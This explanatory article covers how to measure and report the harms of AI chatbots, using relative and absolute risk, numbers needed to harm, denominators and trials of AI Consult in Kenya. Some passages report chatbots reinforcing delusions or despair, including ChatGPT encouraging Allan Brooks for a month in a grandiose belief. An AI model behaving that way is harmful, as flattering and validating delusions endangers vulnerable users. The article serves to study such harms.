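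Readers who saw only the 50% had to guess the underlying risks. Their median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100 were close to the actual risks, but 97% of individual readers got the figures wrong. On average they missed the higher risk by 16 points, whereas readers who had seen the absolute figures and had to recall them missed by 6. That difference is unsurprising, because remembering a number is easier than guessing it. Readers also found the absolute version just as interesting and as easy to understand, which is the more useful result for journalists and companies.

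The study probably understates how badly readers would do with AI figures. Its respondents were volunteers, and about 80% had a degree. Farmer and colleagues also warn that even the median guess might be inaccurate for a rarer or more obscure risk. Few people know even roughly how often a chatbot mishandles a conversation about suicide, so they would have little to base a guess on.

Absolute numbers can confuse people too, even professionals. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, gave 101 Brazilian dentists a scenario in which 4 in 100 patients with gum disease would lose several teeth if untreated, 3 in 100 after treatment, and 2 in 100 after treatment with antibiotics. One group saw those numbers, while the other saw the 4% starting risk and relative reductions of 25% and 50%. Only 31% of the first group and 25% of the second correctly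 answered that treatment would save one patient in 100, or two with antibiotics.

Many dentists who saw absolute numbers wrongly answered that 97 or 98 patients would benefit, because they counted everyone who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. Many who saw relative reductions answered 25 or 50. Large overestimates, of 20 patients or more, were more common with relative reductions (69% of dentists) than with absolute numbers (45%). This suggests that a report should state the difference between the two risks as well as the risks themselves.

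### Applying a result to different users

An AI company may want to use a result from one group of users to predict the harm in another, for example when it launches a product in a new country. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) compares how well different measures generalize from one group to another.

In one example, drugs for high blood pressure multiply the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 in both low-risk and higher-risk people. The drugs prevent 6 strokes per 1,000 people when the starting risk is 15 per 1,000, but 80 when it is 200 per 1,000. Here you could apply the ratio from one group to the other, but applying the difference would give a badly wrong estimate.

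Yet Colnet and colleagues conclude that the risk difference is often easier to generalise, because the difference for a whole population is the average of the differences in its subgroups, weighted by their size. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's users have a history of mental illness, and the chatbot adds 1.1 percentage points to their risk of a crisis and 0.1 points to everyone else's. The overall difference is (0.1 × 1.1) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.2 points. If a companionship app had the same effect on each subgroup, but half its users had such a history, the estimate would be (0.5 × 1.1) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.6 points.

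To make this calculation, researchers need to know only about the characteristics that change the size of the difference and are more common in one population than the other. To average risk ratios correctly, they would also need the starting risk in each subgroup. Risk differences lose some of this advantage when their size depends on the starting risk, as in the stroke example, because researchers then need to know about everything that affects the starting risk.

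Harmful exposures raise a further problem, which Colnet and colleagues illustrate with Russian roulette. One round kills one player in six. If nobody in a study would otherwise have died, the game adds 16.7 percentage points to the risk of death. If 60% of the players would have died of something else during the study, it adds only 6.7 points, because the gun can make a difference only to the other 40%. The ratio of the survival rates with and without the game is five-sixths in both cases.

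This correction is tiny for a rare harm. In the invented chatbot study, 99.6% of the comparison group had no crisis, so very few chatbot users would have had one without the chatbot. A much more important question is whether a chatbot harms people regardless of their previous condition.

Suppose that 4% of users with severe depression would have a crisis within six months without the chatbot. If the chatbot pushes people into crisis at random, it adds about 20 cases per 10,000, the same as for users in general. If it raises risk in proportion to existing vulnerability, the ratio stays at 1.5 and it adds 200 cases per 10,000. The second pattern seems more plausible for a chatbot that reinforces delusions or despair, but no company has published figures with a comparison group that could show which is right. Until one does, the average difference across all users is a poor guide to the risk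 for the most vulnerable, and companies should measure that risk separately.

### "Extremely rare" or "over a million people a week"

OpenAI describes conversations that raise safety concerns, such as those involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, as "extremely rare". It also reports that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is over a million people. Both descriptions are based on the same absolute figure, so a rule against relative figures would not show which is fairer.

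A good argument against leading with the million is that a count grows with the number of users, so it can make a service look dangerous merely because it is popular. If 5% of the 100,000 weekly users of a small companionship app showed the same signs, the count would be only 5,000, but the rate would be 33 times ChatGPT's. Farmer and colleagues warn that absolute numbers can sound more sensational than proportions, as when a newspaper reports that unemployment has risen by 18,000 people instead of by 0.1%.

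But you need the count to work out how much help people require. A health service can't estimate from the word "rare" how many distressed people might call a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it. European drug leaflets also use "rare" more strictly. In them, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 person in 10,000, and one that affects 15 in 10,000 is "uncommon". Signs of distress aren't side effects, so the comparison is loose, but a doctor used to those leaflets would expect "extremely rare" to mean much less than 0.15%.

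Such wording can influence experts as well as the public. *Numbers are not neutral information* describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from hospital. 21% refused when they saw the risk as a percentage, compared with 41% when they saw the same risk as a frequency, meaning a number of people out of a larger group.

Describing a risk only in words is worse still. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only a verbal description of a risk judged it to be higher, and estimated it less accurately, than people who also saw a number. The effect was strongest for low risks. OpenAI printed its percentages alongside the phrase "extremely rare", which is much better than printing the phrase alone.

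A more serious objection is that OpenAI used different formats for the problem and the remedy. It gave the share of users in distress as a small absolute figure and the improvement in responses as a large relative one. Judging by the experiments, this would tend to make the problem look smaller and the remedy look bigger, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

A fair report would use the same formats for both. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists standards for the leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment, and most of them would suit an AI company. They include stating the population and the period, using the same denominator throughout, and describing the uncertainty. If the researchers in the invented study had followed 50,000 people in each group, they could write:

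> Over six months, 60 in every 10,000 users had a crisis, compared with 40 in every 10,000 similar people who did not use the chatbot. That is 20 more per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 11 to 29), or 1.5 times the risk.

Reporting both risks as well as the difference helps to avoid the dentists' mistakes, and it also prevents a company from printing only the version that suits it. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read that it affects 3 more people in 100, on top of a baseline of 10, than when they read that it affects 13 in 100 compared with 10.

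OpenAI can't yet write such a passage about ChatGPT and suicide, because it has no comparison group. With its existing data, it could report that about 15 in 10,000 weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that it doesn't know how many would have done so without ChatGPT. It should add a range that allows for classification errors, since it accepts some false alarms to detect more real cases. Next to the 65%, it could print the number of undesired responses per 10,000 in sensitive conversations before and after the update.

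## The number needed to harm

In the invented chatbot study, the risk of a crisis over six months was 0.6% for users and 0.4% for the comparison group. The difference, 20 extra people per 10,000, is the same as one in 500, so the *number needed to harm* (NNH) is 500. On average, one more person has a crisis for every 500 who use the chatbot for six months. The formula is 1 divided by the absolute risk difference:

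NNH = 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀) = 1 ÷ (0.006 − 0.004) = 500

A smaller NNH means a more harmful product. If the chatbot lowered the risk, swapping the two risks in the calculation would give a number needed to treat (NNT).

*An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* (Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts, 1988) introduced the number needed to treat (NNT) as a way to summarise what a treatment achieves. According to StatsDirect's *Number Needed to Treat*, the paper's example came from a three-year trial of blood pressure drugs. By the late 1990s, some researchers were using "number needed to harm" for treatments that made people worse.

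In the experiments that Cochrane pooled, people understood numbers needed to treat (NNTs) less well than relative or absolute risk reductions. These results cast doubt on Cook and Sackett's argument in *The number needed to treat* (1995) that doctors find it easier to think about a number of patients than a probability. The main advantage of the NNH is that you can divide a number of users by it to estimate how many extra people a product harms.

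### Starting risk and time period

If both risks in the chatbot study were a tenth as large, at 0.06% and 0.04%, the chatbot would still multiply the risk by 1.5, but the NNH would be 5,000. The blood pressure drugs in the earlier stroke example show the same pattern. Cook and Sackett calculate that doctors would need to treat about 13 higher-risk people, but 167 low-risk people, for five years to prevent one stroke.

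Cook and Sackett also offer a shortcut for applying a result to someone with a different starting risk. If the risk ratio is the same for everyone, you divide the study's figure by how many times higher the person's starting risk is. In the earlier example, users with severe depression had ten times the starting risk, so their NNH would be 50.

An NNH also needs a time period. If the chatbot causes 20 extra crises per 10,000 users in every six months of use, the NNH is 500 over six months and about 250 over a year. If it harms only susceptible people, all within the first few weeks, the NNH is 500 over both periods. A reader with only the six-month figure can't tell which is true, so can't convert it into a yearly one.

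*The Number Needed to Treat*, a review of the measure's first 25 years, describes a problem with combining trials of different lengths into a single NNT. An analysis of 22 trials of tiotropium, a drug for chronic lung disease, gave an NNT of 16 "over one year", although the trials had lasted between 3 and 48 months. Calculated separately, the NNT was 72 for the 3-month trials, 15 for the 12-month trials and 250 for the 48-month trials.

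Bender (2010), in *Using and Interpreting Adjusted NNT Measures in Biomedical Research*, lists what readers need besides the number itself: the comparison, the follow-up period, the outcome, the direction of the effect and a confidence interval. If the chatbot study had followed 50,000 people in each group, a full statement would be:

> On average, one more person had a crisis for every 500 who used the chatbot for six months, compared with similar people who did not use it (95% confidence interval about 350 to 900).

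### Confidence intervals that pass through infinity

To get that interval, you divide 1 by each end of the interval for the risk difference. This becomes awkward in a smaller study. With 5,000 people in each group, 30 users and 20 non-users would have a crisis. The difference would still be 20 more per 10,000, but its 95% interval would run from 7.6 fewer to 47.6 more. Those ends convert to an NNT of about 1,300 and an NNH of about 210.

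The best estimate, an NNH of 500, lies within this interval, although it doesn't seem to lie between an NNH of 210 and an NNT of 1,300. *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat* (Altman, 1998) explains why. If the chatbot has no effect, the risk difference is zero and the NNH is infinite, because no number of users would produce an extra crisis. So as the possible harm shrinks from 47.6 extra crises per 10,000 users towards zero, the NNH rises from 210, passes 500 and approaches infinity. Past zero, the chatbot prevents crises, and as the possible benefit grows, the NNT falls from infinity to 1,300.

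Altman suggests writing such a result as "NNTH 500 (NNTH 210 to ∞ to NNTB 1,300)". NNTH is the number of people who must be treated for one more to be harmed, and NNTB is the number who must be treated for one more to benefit.

Researchers had often left out the confidence interval when a result was not statistically significant, or printed only half of it. In one of Altman's examples, a trial compared two drugs for nausea and reported an NNT of −12.5, with an interval from −3.7 to infinity. This made the first drug look worse than the second, or at best equal to it. The full interval continued past infinity to an NNTB of 9.1, so the first drug might also have been considerably better.

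Altman argues that researchers should always give a confidence interval with an NNT. That would stop a critic of the chatbot from quoting "one in 500" from a study too small to show whether the chatbot did harm or good. But an interval with infinity in the middle is hard to read, and the risk difference gives the same information more simply, as 20 more crises per 10,000 users, with a range from about 8 fewer to 48 more. When the interval for the risk difference includes zero, a company would do better to publish that difference and leave out the NNH.

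### Adjusting for differences between users and non-users

A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for differences between the people who choose to use a chatbot and those who don't. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk of a crisis, and 1% of lonely people and 0.2% of other people have a crisis within six months. If half of the users are lonely but only a quarter of the non-users are, the risk will be 0.6% for users and 0.4% for non-users, and the formula will give an NNH of 500 for a harmless chatbot.

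Loneliness is a *confounder* here, a characteristic that affects the risk and is more common in one group than the other. In 2002, Bender and Blettner described how to calculate a "number needed to be exposed" that adjusts for confounders. As Bender explains, researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much the exposure changes the risk for people with each set of characteristics. They average those differences over a population and divide 1 by the average. In the loneliness example, the average difference would be zero and the number needed to be exposed would be infinite. The method can only adjust for characteristics that the researchers measured, so it would not help if they had not asked about loneliness.

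The result also depends on whose risks the researchers average. Averaging over people not yet exposed gives the number needed to be exposed (NNE), which describes the effect of introducing the exposure. Averaging over people already exposed gives the exposure impact number (EIN), which describes the effect of removing it.

In the earlier example, the chatbot added 1.1 percentage points of risk for the 10% of users with a history of mental illness and 0.1 points for everyone else. The average added risk among users was 0.2 points, so the EIN is 500. If only 5% of non-users have such a history, the average added risk among them would be 0.15 points and the NNE about 670. The EIN is the right measure for a company measuring how much harm its product is doing to its current users, while a school district deciding whether to give the chatbot to pupils who have never used one needs an NNE for those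 pupils.

### How an average can hide harm and benefit

Even a perfect trial measures only the net effect. The chatbot might push some people into a crisis and keep others out of one. In the invented study, an NNH of 500, or 20 extra crises per 10,000 users, could mean that the chatbot harmed 20 people and helped nobody. At the other extreme, it could have caused all 60 of the crises among users and prevented all 40 that would otherwise have happened.

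Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, put the relationship into a formula for a treatment that might save or kill people:

Probability of harm = probability of benefit − average effect

People who survive with the treatment are those who would live either way plus those it saves. People who survive without it are those who would live either way plus those it would have killed. Subtracting the second survival rate from the first leaves the share saved minus the share killed, which is the average effect that a trial measures.

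In one invented example, 49% of men with a deadly disease survive if assigned to take a drug and 21% survive if assigned to go without, an average effect of 28 percentage points. The drug might save 28% of men and kill none, or save 49% and kill 21%, and the trial alone can't show which.

Mueller and Pearl then add a survey of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, of whom 70% survived. Each survivor must be able to survive with the drug, without it, or both. The trial shows that 49% of men can survive with it and 21% without it. Those shares add up to 70%, so they can account for all the survivors only if no man belongs to both groups. The drug must therefore save 49% of men, and the probability of harm is 0.49 − 0.28 = 0.21. Women had almost identical results in the trial, but their survey results differed and imply that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none.

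The calculation assumes that people respond to a treatment the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. That may be reasonable for a tablet but is doubtful for a chatbot, because someone who turns to a chatbot in despair will probably use it very differently from a volunteer asked to try it. Mueller and Pearl also picked numbers that give an exact answer, whereas real data usually give only a range.

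A simpler way to find some of what an average hides is to calculate results separately for each group. Bender illustrates this with real data from a Finnish programme to prevent tooth decay, tripling the size of the dataset for the example. Overall, about 12 children had to take part to prevent one case of decay. Among children from white-collar families, the number was 3.4. Among those from blue-collar families, the best estimate was slight harm, with an interval that passed through infinity.

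Mueller and Pearl also criticise the standard formula for the NNT. They argue that if the NNT is the number of people who must be treated to prevent one death, it should be 1 divided by the probability of benefit. For the men in their example, that gives about 2, compared with 3.6 under the usual formula.

The objection to the word "prevent" is right, but the usual formula still answers a useful question. A regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot needs to know how many crises it would add or remove overall. A person deciding whether to use it would also want to know the chance that it will harm them, which might be three times as high as an NNH of 500 suggests. It is therefore safer to say that an NNH of 500 means one more person harmed "on balance" for every 500 users.

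### The Penda Health study

A study of an AI tool in Kenya already reports its results as NNTs. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In early 2025, Penda gave half of its clinical officers access to AI Consult. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one, and they always make the final decision.

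*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda had randomly assigned them within each of 15 clinics. The researchers randomly sampled 5,666 of almost 40,000 visits and asked 108 physicians to rate the records without knowing which group each came from. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

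| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | NNT | Approximate interval for the NNT | Approximate share of visits with an error, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 9 to 16 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 15 to 290 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 12 to 42 | 35% and 29% |
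| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 10 to 26 | 57% and 49% |

Korom and colleagues give no intervals for the NNTs. The approximate intervals in the table are calculated from the published reductions and NNTs, treating the error rate without the tool as exact. The tool's effect on test ordering is very uncertain, since as many as one visit in 15 or as few as one in 290 might benefit.

The NNT of 18.1 means clinicians would have to use the tool in about 18 visits to avoid one diagnostic error. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of them and treatment errors in 29,000.

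These NNTs are low partly because errors were common. More than half of the visits without the tool had a treatment error. In a clinic where 10% of visits had one, the same relative reduction would give an NNT of about 79.

The NNTs also come only from March and April, when Penda was coaching clinicians to use the tool and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. In the first month, before the coaching, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, with an interval that included zero. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might therefore need many more visits to prevent one error.

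The study counts visits with errors, not patients harmed. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

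OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, and several authors work there. Since the physicians didn't know which records came from clinicians with the tool, they could not easily have favoured it on purpose. But OpenAI's commercial interest in the result is a good reason to want a separate trial.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference would give an NNT of 200, but it was not statistically significant, and the data covered only about 39% of visits.

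Patients may also be poor judges of whether a clinician has made a mistake. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). This makes it hard to tell whether the errors did little harm or the phone calls failed to detect it.

### The follow-up trial

A larger test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that did not go away.

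Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The unadjusted counts give an NNH of about 650. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate changed direction, to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. This is an NNT of 200, with a 95% interval from an NNT of 77 through infinity to an NNH of 1,000.

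The adjustment probably made such a difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another had 401 and 1,088. If failures were more common at some clinics than others, the raw counts partly reflect differences between clinics, not just the effect of the tool.

Reports of the trial emphasised the favourable findings. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although it added that the decrease was not statistically significant. Slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, which few readers would have guessed from the article. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put a secondary finding in its headline and mentioned below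 it that the tool had no significant effect on patients.

For that secondary finding, a panel of experts reviewed 2,000 visits and judged that clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The finding is still important because it supports the earlier study's result without relying on physicians chosen by OpenAI. We don't yet know how often a better plan changes what happens to the patient. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

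The trial was also too small to measure rare harms. There were 33 hospitalisations and deaths, 14 in the AI group, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool "safe" in the abstract but warn later in the paper that their data provide little information about rare severe harms. When experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, they judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians can reject bad advice, so these alerts did not necessarily injure patients, but they show how the tool could cause harm as well as prevent it.

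Neither Kenyan study reports an NNH, and published examples for other AI systems are hard to find. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests how often AI systems give potentially harmful medical recommendations, including by leaving out something the patient needs. It also estimates the harm of doing nothing, which could serve as the comparison risk in an NNH. But an NNH based on it would count potentially harmful recommendations, some of which would never reach a patient or would do no damage.

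### From an NNH to a number of people

You can estimate how many extra people a product harms by dividing its number of users by the NNH. If a chatbot has an NNH of 10,000 over a year and a billion people use it throughout that year, it harms an extra 100,000 people, on balance. A user could reasonably ignore a one in 10,000 chance of most harms, but a health service would need to plan for its share of the 100,000 extra people harmed.

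The uncertainty grows with the number of users too. If the interval for the NNH ran from 5,000 to 50,000, the estimate for a billion users would range from 20,000 to 200,000 people harmed.

The calculation also assumes that the billion users resemble the people in the study and use the chatbot about as much. If the study recruited people who talked to the chatbot every day, but half of the billion opened it only a few times a year, the true total could be much lower than 100,000. If the study excluded people with a history of psychosis, the total could be much higher.

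An NNH doesn't measure how serious a harm is or what people gain in return. An NNH of 10,000 would be alarming for suicide but trivial for a mild headache. If the same chatbot also prevented one suicide a year for every 5,000 users, it would prevent 200,000 among a billion users each year. A company that publishes an NNH should therefore publish the NNT for the main benefits next to it, over the same period.

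A harm of this size is very hard to detect. If 40 in every 10,000 people would have a crisis without the chatbot and 41 would have one with it, a trial would need more than six million people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. No university could recruit that many, but the largest AI companies could compare groups of that size among their own users.

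## Defining the exposure, the harmful event and the denominator

Before a company could compare millions of its own users, it would have to decide who counts as exposed to the chatbot, which events count as harm, and what to divide the number of events by. These decisions were easy in the imaginary migraine trial, because 1,000 people took the same tablet for twelve weeks and 60 of them developed insomnia. With a chatbot, changing any one of these decisions can make the result several times larger or smaller.

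### What counts as using the chatbot

A drug's ingredients stay the same throughout a trial, but OpenAI keeps replacing the models behind ChatGPT. A study of people who used it from August to December 2025 would cover at least two versions of GPT-5, and OpenAI's tests suggest that the later one handled conversations about psychosis and mania much better. If the study found harm, nobody could tell whether the current version was responsible.

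Safety can differ greatly between models. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had software play users with conditions such as depression and psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A second program scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging about 1, followed by GPT-5 at about 3, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but Grok was an exception, so researchers can't assume that the latest version is the safest.

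Two people can also get different replies from the same model on the same day. One may have switched on memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations, or written instructions about how it should behave. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the model a user selected may not be the one that answered. Researchers would therefore need the company's logs to know what each person was exposed to. A usable description of the exposure might be:

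> Exposure means having at least one conversation a week with the chatbot, with memory on, between 1 March and 31 August. The company replaced the default model on 10 May, and results appear separately for each version.

Many people also use more than one chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a pre-registered trial in which 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. To stop people from switching to another product, the researchers blocked 36 services in participants' browsers. They could detect forbidden messages only on ChatGPT, and relied on participants to report using other assistants. A company that studied only its own logs would do worse, because it would count someone who switched to a competitor as unexposed.

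### What plays the part of dose

In a drug trial, researchers can assign people to take 10 or 20 milligrams and see whether the higher dose does more harm. People who use chatbots decide for themselves how much to use them, and their state of mind may influence that choice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, offers some evidence of this. In the survey, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using AI for mental health support than people with milder or no symptoms.

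Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. At least moderate depression affected 32% of those who used AI daily and 26% of the rest. The survey asked about use and mood at the same time, so it can't show that AI caused the difference. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more. These figures give a number needed to harm of about 16, which would imply a very serious public health problem, only if the whole difference is assumed to be an effect of AI.

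The survey's results also do not fit a simple dose effect, in which heavier use would go with more symptoms. On a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, income and similar characteristics. The difference was only 0.86 points for people who used it several times a day.

What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it, but the evidence conflicts. Perlis and colleagues found that personal use was linked to depression, but found no link for work or school use. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depression and overall frequency of use. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship, programming or help with writing had slightly more. All the associations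 were weak, and the one for companionship was weaker than the one for writing.

Zhao and colleagues' trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned who would give up AI for two weeks. Those people became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations). The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with their previous daily minutes of AI use. This could mean that years of use are a better measure of dose than daily minutes.

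The evidence for that conclusion has limitations. Participants estimated their own minutes, and the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it could not compare heavy users with very light ones. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to how long they have used AI. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. This difference could have distorted the main result despite the researchers' adjustments.

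The length of a single conversation could also serve as a measure of dose. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The test design may explain part of that rise, since the software playing the user was trying to provoke a failure. The tests also stopped after ten exchanges at most, whereas Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that real spirals into delusion often take hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

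Exposure to a chatbot has no single measure comparable to a drug's dose in milligrams. Until researchers know which measure predicts harm, a company should report results by daily minutes, months of use, conversation length and purpose, and set the cut-offs before it sees the results. A company that defines "heavy user" afterwards can probably find a definition that makes the product look harmless.

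### Per user, per message or per hour

Suppose a general chatbot has a million users in a week and 500 of them have a mental health crisis, while a companionship app has 100,000 users and 100 of them have a crisis. The app's users chat for an average of ten hours that week, and the chatbot's users for an average of one hour.

| | General chatbot | Companionship app |
|---|---|---|
| Crises in the week | 500 | 100 |
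| Users | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Conversations | 5 million | 2 million |
| Messages | 50 million | 100 million |
| Hours | 1 million | 1 million |
| Crises per million users | 500 | 1,000 |
| Crises per million conversations | 100 | 50 |
| Crises per million messages | 10 | 1 |
| Crises per million hours | 500 | 100 |

The app's rate is twice the chatbot's per user, but half the chatbot's per conversation and a tenth of it per message. Each company could therefore truthfully advertise its product as the safer one by choosing which denominator to report.

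For harm to people, the number of users over a stated period is usually the best denominator. A parent wants to know the chance that a child will be harmed this year, and a hospital wants to know how many patients to expect. Rates per message or per hour also give companies an incentive to keep people online. If the companionship app persuaded its users to chat for twenty hours a week and the number of crises stayed the same, its rate per hour would halve.

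Messages and conversations are better denominators for the quality of a model's answers, because each answer is a new chance to make a mistake. But a few people can still dominate the count. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed a transcript of more than a million words between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, which had encouraged him for nearly a month to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Brooks would add one to a count of affected users, but he could add hundreds or thousands to a count of flagged messages.

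The period is as important as the unit. Converting a weekly figure to a yearly one requires knowing how many of the same people show signs in more than one week. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and the same people use ChatGPT all year. The yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, about 2% if each affected person had one episode that lasted four weeks, and 7.8% (52 times the weekly figure) if a completely different group showed signs each week.

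People also start and stop using ChatGPT, so more people use it over a year than in any one week, and the yearly share has a larger denominator. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing how many of each week's flagged users it had also flagged the week before, and the share of all users during the year that it flagged at least once.

New injuries are easier to add up. If ten users a week go to hospital for self-harm for the first time, the total for the year is 520. Researchers can divide this by *person-years*, in which one person who uses the chatbot for a year counts the same as two people who use it for six months each. If the chatbot had an average of a million users over the year, the rate would be 520 per million person-years.

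### Why Waymo's denominator works

Miles driven are a good denominator for reporting the harms of driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The relative reduction is 82%, and the absolute reduction is 3.1 crashes per million miles, or one fewer injury crash for about every 320,000 miles driven.

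Miles work well here because a car can crash on any mile, whoever is driving, and because mileage figures exist for both groups. Waymo's cars log their own mileage, and states estimate how far everyone else drives. The events are also fairly easy to recognise, since it is clear whether an airbag inflated, and a federal order requires Waymo to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury.

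Human drivers' injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's comparison with them depends heavily on where its cars drive. Waymo therefore weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars spend most time, and excludes freeways. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That estimate is national and may be wrong for these cities, but the reduction would still be about 74% even if people had reported every crash.

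An independent analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers often don't report real collisions. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads, 22% qualified.

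By that definition, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others don't publish their mileage. Its researchers also read the crash reports one by one. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the analysis, describes this method as "unsustainable" as the number of cars grows.

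Hours with a chatbot vary much more than miles of driving. One user may spend an hour on a spreadsheet and another may spend it discussing whether life is worth living, and only the second is in much danger from a bad answer about suicide. Comparing chatbots on the same topics, using rates by topic like those of Sharma and colleagues, is the nearest equivalent to comparing cars on the same streets. This would make the comparison of answers fairer, but an injury rate would still need the number of people as its denominator.

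### Risky answers, signs of distress and injuries

A chatbot could give instructions for self-harm to a novelist who only wants them for a plot, which is a risky answer even though nobody in the conversation is in distress. Someone else might show distress by telling the chatbot that they want to die, then get an excellent reply, call a friend and not be injured. A third person might hurt themselves after months of late-night conversations with the chatbot in which neither wrote anything alarming.

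Companies mostly count risky answers and signs of distress because these can be found in transcripts. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Some of the patients at highest risk say very little, while others who sound completely detached from reality may be no danger to anyone. Transcripts also barely show some harms, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel and whether they would consider evidence against their beliefs, then tracking their sleep and behaviour.

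For injuries, researchers need a case definition that two people could apply to the same records and get the same answer. One for self-harm might be:

> A case of self-harm is an injury that the patient caused on purpose and that a hospital treated and recorded. Visits by the same person within seven days count as one case. Suicidal thoughts without an injury do not count.

This definition doesn't mention the chatbot, so researchers can also apply it to people who don't use one. Nobody in a comparison group without chatbots could have "AI psychosis", the media's name for delusions that develop during chatbot use. Its rate in that group would be zero, and every case would seem to be caused by the chatbot. Researchers should instead count new episodes of psychosis in both groups.

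Researchers can check a definition by asking several people to apply it independently. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning a chatbot's replies were, pairs of clinicians agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between an automated judge's ratings and a clinician's was slightly higher, at 0.49.

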